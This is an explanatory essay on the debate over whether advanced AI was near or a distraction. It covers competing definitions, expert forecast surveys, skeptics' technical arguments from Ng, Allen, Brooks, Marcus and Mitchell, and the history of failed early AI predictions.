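# Was advanced AI near, or a distraction from other technologies? The dispute of the 2010s and early 2020s

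## What was the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

Between about 2010 and 2022, researchers, investors, funders and journalists argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence deserved serious attention. "Advanced" meant well beyond the software of the day, which could recognise faces or recommend films but could not do the job of a scientist or an office worker. Advocates thought such AI had a real chance of arriving within decades, that it might matter more than any rival technology, and that people should start preparing. Skeptics thought it too remote or too minor to deserve priority. The two camps often hardly engaged with each other. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) described concern among some people about very capable machines coming within a few decades, while others ignored the issue or took it for science fiction.

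### Three claims that often travelled together

Skeptics tended to mix three claims. The first was that advanced AI would not come in the foreseeable future. The second was that, if it did come, it would not change the world more than other technologies do. The third was that money, talent and public attention would do more good elsewhere.

A remark by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng shows how the questions of timing and priority were mixed. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that" (quoted in Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy). His argument moves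 from timing to priority without addressing the size of AI's impact. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone 2019) notes that Ng elsewhere compared AI's future impact to that of electricity. So he thought ordinary AI would matter a great deal but saw no use in working on the problem of evil AI.

Any one of the three claims, about timing, size and priority, can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a foundation has one grant to give in 2016. If advanced AI will arrive in 2100 and transform the economy, but making it safe will take eighty years of work, only the timing claim is true. The priority claim is false because the foundation should start funding that work now. If AI will arrive in 2030 and matter about as much as antibiotics did, but so few others are funding work on it that one more grant does more good there than anywhere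 else, only the size claim is true. If AI will arrive in 2030 and transform the economy, but nothing the foundation could fund would change the outcome, only the priority claim is true, and the grant should go to malaria nets.

People did use one claim to support another, and reasonably so. Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have stayed a focus area for Open Philanthropy even if he had not thought it had a real chance of transforming the world within 20 years, but that he would not have ranked it as high without that view. He left his other reasons, about how few others funded the work and how much a funder could achieve, for another essay.

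The claims also need different evidence. The date advanced AI arrives can settle the claim about timing. The claim about size needs measures of growth, health and scientific output, which tend to lag behind the technology. The claim about priority is the hardest to check, because it depends on what the money would have achieved if spent elsewhere and on whether the early work helped. A skeptic can therefore be wrong about timing and still be right about priority.

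### From image recognition to ChatGPT

A series of results in deep learning kept the dispute going. A deep-learning model passes its input through many layers of calculation. A training procedure called backpropagation calculates how to adjust the numbers inside each layer so that the output comes closer to the right answer. The model learns what a cat looks like from examples, without anyone having to describe one. *Deep learning* (2015), a review in *Nature*, lists speech recognition, object recognition, drug discovery and genomics among the fields that the method had dramatically improved.

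The result that drew attention came in 2012, in an annual contest to label photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the kind of network behind it, which had 60 million adjustable parameters and learned from 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. The contest usually measured error as the share of pictures for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. By Karnofsky's figures, the best team's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The drop in 2012 was 9.4 percentage points, when about 3 was normal for a year.

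In 2014 the subject reached the newspapers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book on machines far more capable than people and the dangers they might bring. In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, 2014). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and that slow biological evolution could not keep up (AFP, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race*, 2014). The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* added that others were less gloomy.

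These warnings made the question famous, but they also associated it with the worst case. Ng's remark about AI "turning evil" doesn't address the less dramatic claim that AI might become very important. Someone could accept that claim and still find Hawking's scenario far-fetched.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, came next. Its developer, DeepMind, was a laboratory that Google had bought for $500 million. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat a professional in eight games out of ten, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, in four out of five. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether this should have surprised anyone, given the money and hardware behind the program.

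Then attention moved to language models. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. In 2020 the company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which could take on many new tasks after seeing only a few examples of each. In a later revision of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cited work suggesting that bigger models and more data would keep improving performance "with no plateau in sight". In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could talk to. It had 100 million users within two months, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

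By December 2026 AI systems could do much that skeptics of the 2010s had thought was far off. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that public models succeed about half the time at technical tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI had also begun to help build AI. Sarma and colleagues note that in February 2026 OpenAI called its new GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The economy looks far less changed. Machines still do not do every job better and more cheaply than people, and the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

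### What people meant by advanced AI

Whether this outcome counts as the arrival of "advanced AI" depends on which term is used. The four in common use were transformative AI, superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI. The rough one is AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. The detailed one covers anything that fits at least one of these descriptions:

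- Systems that can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology, where that technology later gets the main credit for a change on that scale.
- Systems that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built on AI that is itself the main driver of such a change.

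The rough definition concerns AI's effects, so one can apply it with confidence only after they have occurred. Systems in a laboratory could meet the detailed definition, which concerns the ability to do jobs, before any firm had used them. Karnofsky granted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expected that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. Whether machines with such abilities would produce a new industrial revolution is the same question that was at issue in the dispute about size.

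Open Philanthropy reported in a later note that most people who encountered the definition also misjudged its scale. They took it to mean the "4th industrial revolution" discussed in business, a term that usually refers to something much smaller. The note's chart of six measures of human well-being and power shows far more change after the first industrial revolution than from the Black Death, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. But a footnote loosens the claim by requiring only that the effects be more or less "locked in" within the next few decades, as those of the industrial revolution perhaps were by 1810, when most of the visible change was still to come. This makes the claim harder to test, because an advocate can concede that growth looks ordinary in 2026 and still say the transformation is already on its way.

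Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to clear up the confusion by dividing "transformative" into three levels. Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. Only this last level corresponds to what Karnofsky meant, so someone who called AI "transformative, like electricity" sounded like an advocate but expected a smaller change than Karnofsky's definition required.

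The other terms compare machines with people. Bostrom used "superintelligence" for any mind that thinks far better than people do in almost every field that matters. AGI has no agreed meaning. Karnofsky took Wikipedia's definition, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many other definitions. In 1997, Gubrud defined AGI as systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company reportedly also had an agreement with Microsoft that defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

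More evidence does not always settle such differences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes how a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and defenders largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of AGI.

Müller and Bostrom coined the term HLMI for their survey of 2012 and 2013 because the existing labels would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups. They defined it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified "most".

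Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be, for the most part, the least demanding of the four terms. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up research enormously while being useless at most jobs. It would then be transformative without being AGI, HLMI or a superintelligence. Transformative AI could therefore be reached in more ways, and Karnofsky said that this mattered to his view of when it would arrive.

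### Why the choice of term moves the date

The most obvious reason is that some definitions are harder to meet than others. A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person should come before one that does everything better than anyone. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the name HLMI but changed the target to machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They noted that earlier surveys used weaker definitions and so should give earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A single chart of "HLMI forecasts" from 2012 to 2019 may therefore combine forecasts of three different events.

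Researchers gave very different forecasts for two targets that look almost identical. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, but full automation of labor an even chance only by 2116. The gap is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 survey had shown a similar gap, with forecasts of 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation of labor.

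Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about labor first had to think through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have answered about when employers would actually replace people, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the later date as requiring economic deployment, which the question's wording rules out. An advocate could quote the HLMI date, 2047, and a skeptic the labor date, 2116, from the same survey.

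Forecasters often have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. AI researchers typically forecast the capability and economists the economic effects, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster, as ChatGPT's first two months showed, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long.

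## Why did many researchers think advanced AI was too far off to plan for?

Researchers who doubted that advanced AI was near seldom gave a date for it. They reasoned from the systems they worked with, whose faults they saw every day, and from how far those systems fell short of a human mind. Several of their arguments described the AI of the time well. As predictions they did worse, though some parts held up for years.

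### The shortage of labelled data

Andrew Ng had built AI at Google before moving to Baidu, the Chinese search company. In the same interview as his remark about Mars, Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015), he explained why he thought human-level AI would need new ideas. Most deep learning at the time was supervised, meaning that people supplied the right answer with every example, such as the word "cat" for a photograph or the Chinese translation of an English sentence. Ng pointed out that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the matching English and Chinese text in the world, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people must learn in a very different way.

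In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, Ng added that supervised learning produced almost all the economic and social value of deep learning, and that a shortage of labelled examples held it back. He was hopeful about unsupervised learning, which does not need labels, but wrote that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come.

That admission is hard to square with his "hundreds of years". If nobody can predict when the missing idea will arrive, he can't know that it is centuries away. A commenter made a similar point in a discussion of Ng's interview on the forum LessWrong, OphilaDros's *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (2015). The commenter wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, was not confident that such AI would come soon. MIRI's view, according to the commenter, was that being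 uncertain did not guarantee there would be enough time.

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, also thought human-level AI was distant. The blogger Scott Alexander collected his statements and those of many other researchers in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). LeCun called the singularity, when machines outstrip people, "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". He also feared hype, which he said had killed AI four times in five decades. When asked to clarify, though, he said that people should still think about the risk, design precautions and set guidelines, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering was widely used.

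The breakthrough that Ng could not date came within a few years. Nobody has to label text for a language model, because the next word in any sentence serves as the right answer. Almost everything people have written became training material, which ended the shortage Ng's argument depended on. LeCun had proposed much the same method for video, predicting the next frame instead of the next word. Ng's remark about translation has held up better. Language models became fluent by training on vastly more text than any person reads, so people probably do learn differently, though machines got a long way without learning as people do.

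### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a more theoretical case in 2011. He and Mark Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, by a group that studies AI forecasts, breaks the argument into premises:

- Faster computers are not enough. Human-level AI also needs the right software.
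- That software can come from a detailed science of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or from an equivalent that someone builds from scratch.
- Brain science will not get there by 2045, because it advances irregularly and each level of detail exposes a more complicated one below.
- A copy will not work either, since even a perfect scan is useless to someone who doesn't know how the parts behave.
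- AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, shows no exponential improvement, and runs into the same growing complexity.

Allen called this growing difficulty the "complexity brake". He and Greaves wrote that understanding the structure of the brain was "getting harder as we learn more", in a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They contrasted the brain with a computer, whose billions of transistors are all alike. Evolution had shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, according to the extract in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*.

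Within days, Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate things they do not understand. Allen had partly anticipated this with his point about scans. AI Impacts objected instead that Allen had measured nothing. Someone may know that progress is slow and much work remains without knowing whether it will be finished before 2045.

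The premise about building from scratch proved to be the weak one. Engineers write a language model's training procedure, which sets billions of numbers that no engineer chose or can fully interpret. So people built machines that write and reason without first explaining how humans do it. Cannon was right that this didn't require understanding, although nobody did it by scanning a brain. Allen's date is still nineteen years away, but his main reason for expecting machines to miss it had failed by the early 2020s.

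### Frisbees and iPods

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and founded the robot maker iRobot, was more interested in the people who judged the machines than in the machines themselves. He made his central point in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015) and gave it in full in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017).

Brooks observed that people credited programs that captioned photographs with knowledge the programs did not have. We can safely assume that a person who says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The captioning programs had no chance of answering such questions. Brooks called the successful captioning "performance" and the knowledge that people wrongly inferred from it "competence". Similarly, a small change to the rules of Go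 would have thrown AlphaGo off, though not a human player.

Brooks drew his warning about exponential growth from his own fundraising. He used to show sponsors that the storage on a $400 iPod had doubled four times between 2002 and 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160, and ask what they would do with the storage to come. Had it then doubled every year for another ten years, the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 held 256. The growth stopped because users already had enough room for their music, photographs and apps. Brooks thought that people were making the same mistake about deep learning by expecting exponential progress to continue. He called its success "an isolated event", thirty years in the making, and thought that others might follow but that no law determined how often.

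The advocates told Brooks that he didn't grasp how powerful AGI would be. He answered that nobody knew how to build AGI or what its properties were, so people could attribute any power to it and nobody could refute them. He argued that Isaac Newton, if handed an iPhone, might just as reasonably guess that it could turn lead into gold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, accepted part of the point about performance. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he noted that the first impressive feats machines achieve are likely to be those that people had most overrated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine can play chess without any general method. But he thought AlphaGo was different, because its designers had applied fairly general techniques to Go.

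Later systems showed that Yudkowsky was right about this. A model that captions the Frisbee photograph can now answer all of Brooks's questions about it. People still overestimate what a good answer implies, but the gap between performance and competence has narrowed a great deal. The iPod example is weaker, because it gives no way to tell when a trend will stop. iPod storage stopped growing when customers had enough of it, but in 2026 there was still demand for more capable AI, and AI was still improving.

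Brooks had a stronger argument about how slowly new technology spreads. Factories in 2017, including brand-new ones, still ran on a type of controller that dated from 1968, and one large manufacturer of these controllers told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. But this argument is about when AI would have effects, and advanced AI could exist long before factories bought it.

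### Easy things are hard

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made the most detailed technical criticism. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) listed ten limits of deep learning and traced most of them to one problem, which was that a network does well on cases that resemble its training examples but badly on other cases.

He illustrated this with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they were given, a rule a child would have seen at once. The numbers were in binary, and he trained the networks only on even ones. They copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1.

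Marcus argued that larger networks had the same trouble. Jia and Liang had tested sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage of text, and found that adding a distracting sentence cut their average accuracy from 75% to 36%. A program that played the video game Breakout at an expert level failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Marcus also gave questions that anyone can answer without special training, such as whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient, or whether sticking a pin in a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. He wanted researchers to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to variables, as algebra does.

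In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute described four fallacies that led experts to keep underestimating how far off advanced AI was. One was to treat every success as a step toward general intelligence. She quoted an engineer who compared this to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming progress toward the moon. Another was to name a program or test after the human skill its makers hoped for. When systems beat people on a test of "reading comprehension", headlines announced that computers read better than people, though the systems had often found statistical shortcuts to the answers. A third was to assume that intelligence needs only a brain, when much evidence from psychology ties thinking to the body.

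The remaining fallacy Mitchell identified was the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that a billion years of evolution had made seeing and moving so effortless for people that they don't notice how difficult these are, while abstract reasoning is a recent and thin addition. Mitchell concluded that machines lacked common sense, the knowledge of objects, causes and other people that infants begin to acquire early, and that no one knew how to supply it.

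Marcus and Mitchell both counted Ng among the people overselling AI, though newspapers quoted him as the sober voice against Musk and Hawking. In 2016 Ng had written that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thought he vastly underrated what goes on in that second. Marcus noted that when researchers showed an image classifier a specially made plastic turtle, it took the turtle for a rifle, a mistake no healthy person would make.

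### What fell and what held

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Marcus returned to the subject in a *Nautilus* essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that making language models bigger would not give them real comprehension.

Predictions about language failed first. Models now easily answer the questions about the shirt and the carrot. They also follow long texts well enough to discuss a character's motives, one of several harder challenges Marcus proposed for the field in 2018. Predictions about programming failed next, as METR's results on day-long technical tasks show.

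Mathematics is a more complicated case. Marcus wrote in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inference, but by late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had been open for decades. Some of these systems, however, write their proofs in a formal language that an ordinary program checks line by line. Marcus could fairly call that the kind of hybrid he wanted, although the neural network comes up with the proofs. The result did not contradict Mitchell, who had listed "solving complex mathematical problems" with chess, Go and translation among the tasks that are relatively easy for machines. Her list of the hardest challenges included making sense of a scene, walking down a crowded pavement and holding a conversation, but AI systems could hold a conversation within two years of her paper.

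Physical skill remained difficult for machines much longer, as Moravec's paradox implies. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a January 2025 judgment, evidently Brooks's, that humanoid robots were not about to take over jobs that involve physical interaction with the world. Later that year, in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks objected that makers of humanoids were training them on videos of people at work, which do not record touch.

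In January, Brooks also said he did not expect AI to replace coders or scientists soon. His prediction was about whole jobs, and most programmers and scientists still had theirs in December 2026. But it would have misled anyone who used it to judge what AI could do.

Reliability is the other limit that lasted. Marcus complained in 2018 that deep learning works on a large part of a problem, but its answers "often cannot be fully trusted". METR's measure counts a task as within a model's reach even if the model fails at it half the time. A mathematician can discard the failures, especially when a program checks the proofs, but a hospital often cannot.

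### From "far off" to "nothing to do yet"

Distance alone would not make work on the risks pointless, but Ng also doubted its value because, with nothing to study, he did not know how to work on the problem productively. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported him as saying that he had no objection to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one. In his Quora answer he went further, saying that fear of these risks was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should be preparing for job losses.

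The comparison with Mars makes this look more obvious than it is. A Martian colony could become overcrowded only after a long series of visible events, starting with a first landing. The crowding itself would take generations, so everyone would have time to respond. The main disagreement was about whether advanced AI would give similar notice. Brooks thought it would. He wrote that merely annoying machines would appear long before any malevolent superintelligence, and that people would learn from living with them. Alexander thought much of the disagreement depended on this question, since some people expected events to move too fast for anyone to prepare once they began. He found the two camps surprisingly close on what to do in practice. Both wanted a few capable people to start on the problem, and neither wanted a panic or a ban on research.

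Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave an answer that does not depend on AI advancing quickly. He said that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky repeated the example and added that anyone who proposes waiting should be able to say what should happen later, and when. He also cited existing technical papers on AI safety, including a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and others, as evidence that there was work to do.

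Ng's doubt was still partly justified. The research that Yudkowsky described in 2017 concerned machines that pursue an explicit goal in a modelled environment. The first systems that came to matter predicted text, and some of the earlier theory fitted them poorly. Researchers who start early run a real risk of preparing for the wrong kind of machine. That risk is a reason to spread their work over several possibilities, but it does not show that nothing can be done.

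### Rutherford, Szilard and the missing alarm

Russell offered another example to people who were sure that advanced AI was centuries away. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard then conceived of the chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. He did so less than twenty-four hours later, by Russell's account, which Alexander quotes.

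Yudkowsky gave similar cases. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran one himself three years later. Yudkowsky argued that "fifty years" in such cases tends to mean "I do not see how to do it", and that an expert feels this way whether the answer is decades away or already in someone else's laboratory. Experts also judge a problem's difficulty by the tools they have, even though later researchers will have better ones.

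Yudkowsky chose cases in which the pessimists were wrong, and he acknowledged that sixty years earlier people had also been saying AI was "fifty years" away. His examples therefore cannot show that AI was near in 2017, only that an expert's confident claim that a technology is far off is weak evidence that it is. Szilard's case also partly supports the skeptics, because nine years passed between his idea and Fermi's reactor, which gave the few who knew of it some time to prepare.

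Some skeptics proposed waiting for a clear signal. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries", achievements that would show advanced AI was approaching. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied in *New article from Oren Etzioni* that the time between the canaries and AGI might be too short to be useful. Yudkowsky had already argued that no signal would work, citing a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. A fire alarm gets people out of a building because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky said the signs of approaching AGI would always be open to argument.

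He had tested the skeptics' foresight at a conference panel where most members agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one member named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. Another named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. Programs at the time scored 50 to 60%. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, so the Winograd prediction held for two years but not for three, while the dishwasher prediction held for longer.

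ChatGPT came closer to being an alarm than anything Yudkowsky had expected. It brought the subject to wide public attention, and some prominent researchers publicly changed their minds. Yudkowsky had imagined that, in the last years before AGI, skeptics would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. By 2026 AI did both, but researchers still disagreed about how far away AGI was.

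### Who changed their minds

The best-known change of mind was Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2015 Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation, told the *New Yorker* that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Two years later, as Marcus recounts, he said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because it depended on labelled data, and thought that researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods. In May 2023 he left Google and told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

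Hinton's reason was nearly the opposite of Ng's point about translation. In a remark that Mitchell quotes, Hinton had once predicted that a machine would probably need trillions of connections, as the brain has, to understand documents as people do. By 2023 he thought that language models with perhaps a hundredth of the brain's connections knew far more than any one person, and he concluded that backpropagation might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. People learn better by Ng's measure, the amount of text a learner must read, but machines do better by Hinton's, the number of connections needed to store what is learned. Neither comparison settles how far machines can go, but Hinton concluded from his that they could overtake the brain without resembling it.

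The other skeptics changed their views less. Ng told NBC News in late 2025 that AI was amazing and also highly limited, and that current training methods were too laborious to reach AGI by themselves. In the *New York Times* that September, Marcus took the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign that scaling alone had reached its limits, and he again called for hybrid systems. Mitchell said at the NeurIPS conference in December that researchers should test AI the way psychologists test babies and animals, with controls that rule out shortcuts. All three made these comments before the advances of 2026.

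LeCun's estimate changed more than his argument did. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, which was close to what some advocates were saying. He still held that language models would not reach it. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta (formerly Facebook) to found a company whose systems would learn how the physical world works, partly from video.

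## Did the failure of earlier AI predictions justify doubting new ones?

In the 2010s, it seemed sensible to discount new promises about AI, even without a technical argument against deep learning, because researchers had promised thinking machines before and had not delivered them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on an economics blog, gives a careful version of this argument. It grants that early overoptimism does not prove later optimism baseless, but suggests that the most imaginative experts may get so excited by their advances that they understate the difficulties.

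In a report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the history behind this argument. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down famous predictions in their original sources. He found that the false alarms were real but that people often exaggerated them.

### What the pioneers predicted

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of a banquet speech from November 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, both founders of the field, based these predictions on a handful of programs: one of their own that found proofs of theorems,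 one that played checkers fairly well, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music.

Computers took forty years to beat the world chess champion, not the ten Simon had predicted. AI systems were proving important new theorems by 2026, but that was decades after his deadline. Simon also said in his speech that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, though he gave no date. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech, so his optimism was far from universal even then.

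In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a failed forecast of human-level AI, but Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep many jobs where machines would have the smallest advantage, including work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services. Simon was distinguishing what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do. His claim about what they could do was still badly wrong in 1980, but he was not predicting HLMI in the sense of the later surveys, which requires machines to be cheaper than people at everything.

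I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, changed his predictions between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978, at a cost of $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the century ended. By 1970 he expected that machine in 1994, plus or minus ten years. This central estimate was fifteen years later than his 1959 one, although it was for a more capable machine.

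One of the most quoted predictions may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach on Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey was ready to explore the moon for months on its own, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

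Minsky later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent machine to take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, or of Minsky repeating it before 1981. Even if we disregard the quotation in *Life*, Minsky was too optimistic, because he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

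### How often researchers raised the alarm

Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched the field, and 1973. Some of the optimism came from chess. Early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought, and that they could then apply the same principles elsewhere. Many also expected to find out within a few years how people think.

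In 1966 a US advisory committee saw no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks, the ancestors of deep learning, had severe limits, and funding for neural network research nearly stopped. Around 1973 the American military's research agency cut its spending on AI. In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report, after which the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Some historians call this period the first AI winter. Others disagree about the dates, and Nils Nilsson describes the decade from 1975 as a boom, because the promise of useful applications kept money coming in.

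The histories agree, though, that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. A program called R1 configured orders for the computer maker DEC and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The whole industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Investors were buying commercial tools, and hardly anyone was promising them a machine with human intelligence. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser used contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computing power. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn one another against exaggeration.

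Someone who said in 2015 that researchers had been promising human-level AI every decade since the 1950s was wrong. Researchers had made such promises during only one period, of about seventeen years, and had then grown cautious. When LeCun said that hype had killed AI four times, he was presumably also counting commercial disappointments such as the one that followed expert systems. The failed predictions of the field's founders are still some reason to doubt new ones, but they would be a stronger reason if researchers had kept making them.

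### Who doubted at the time

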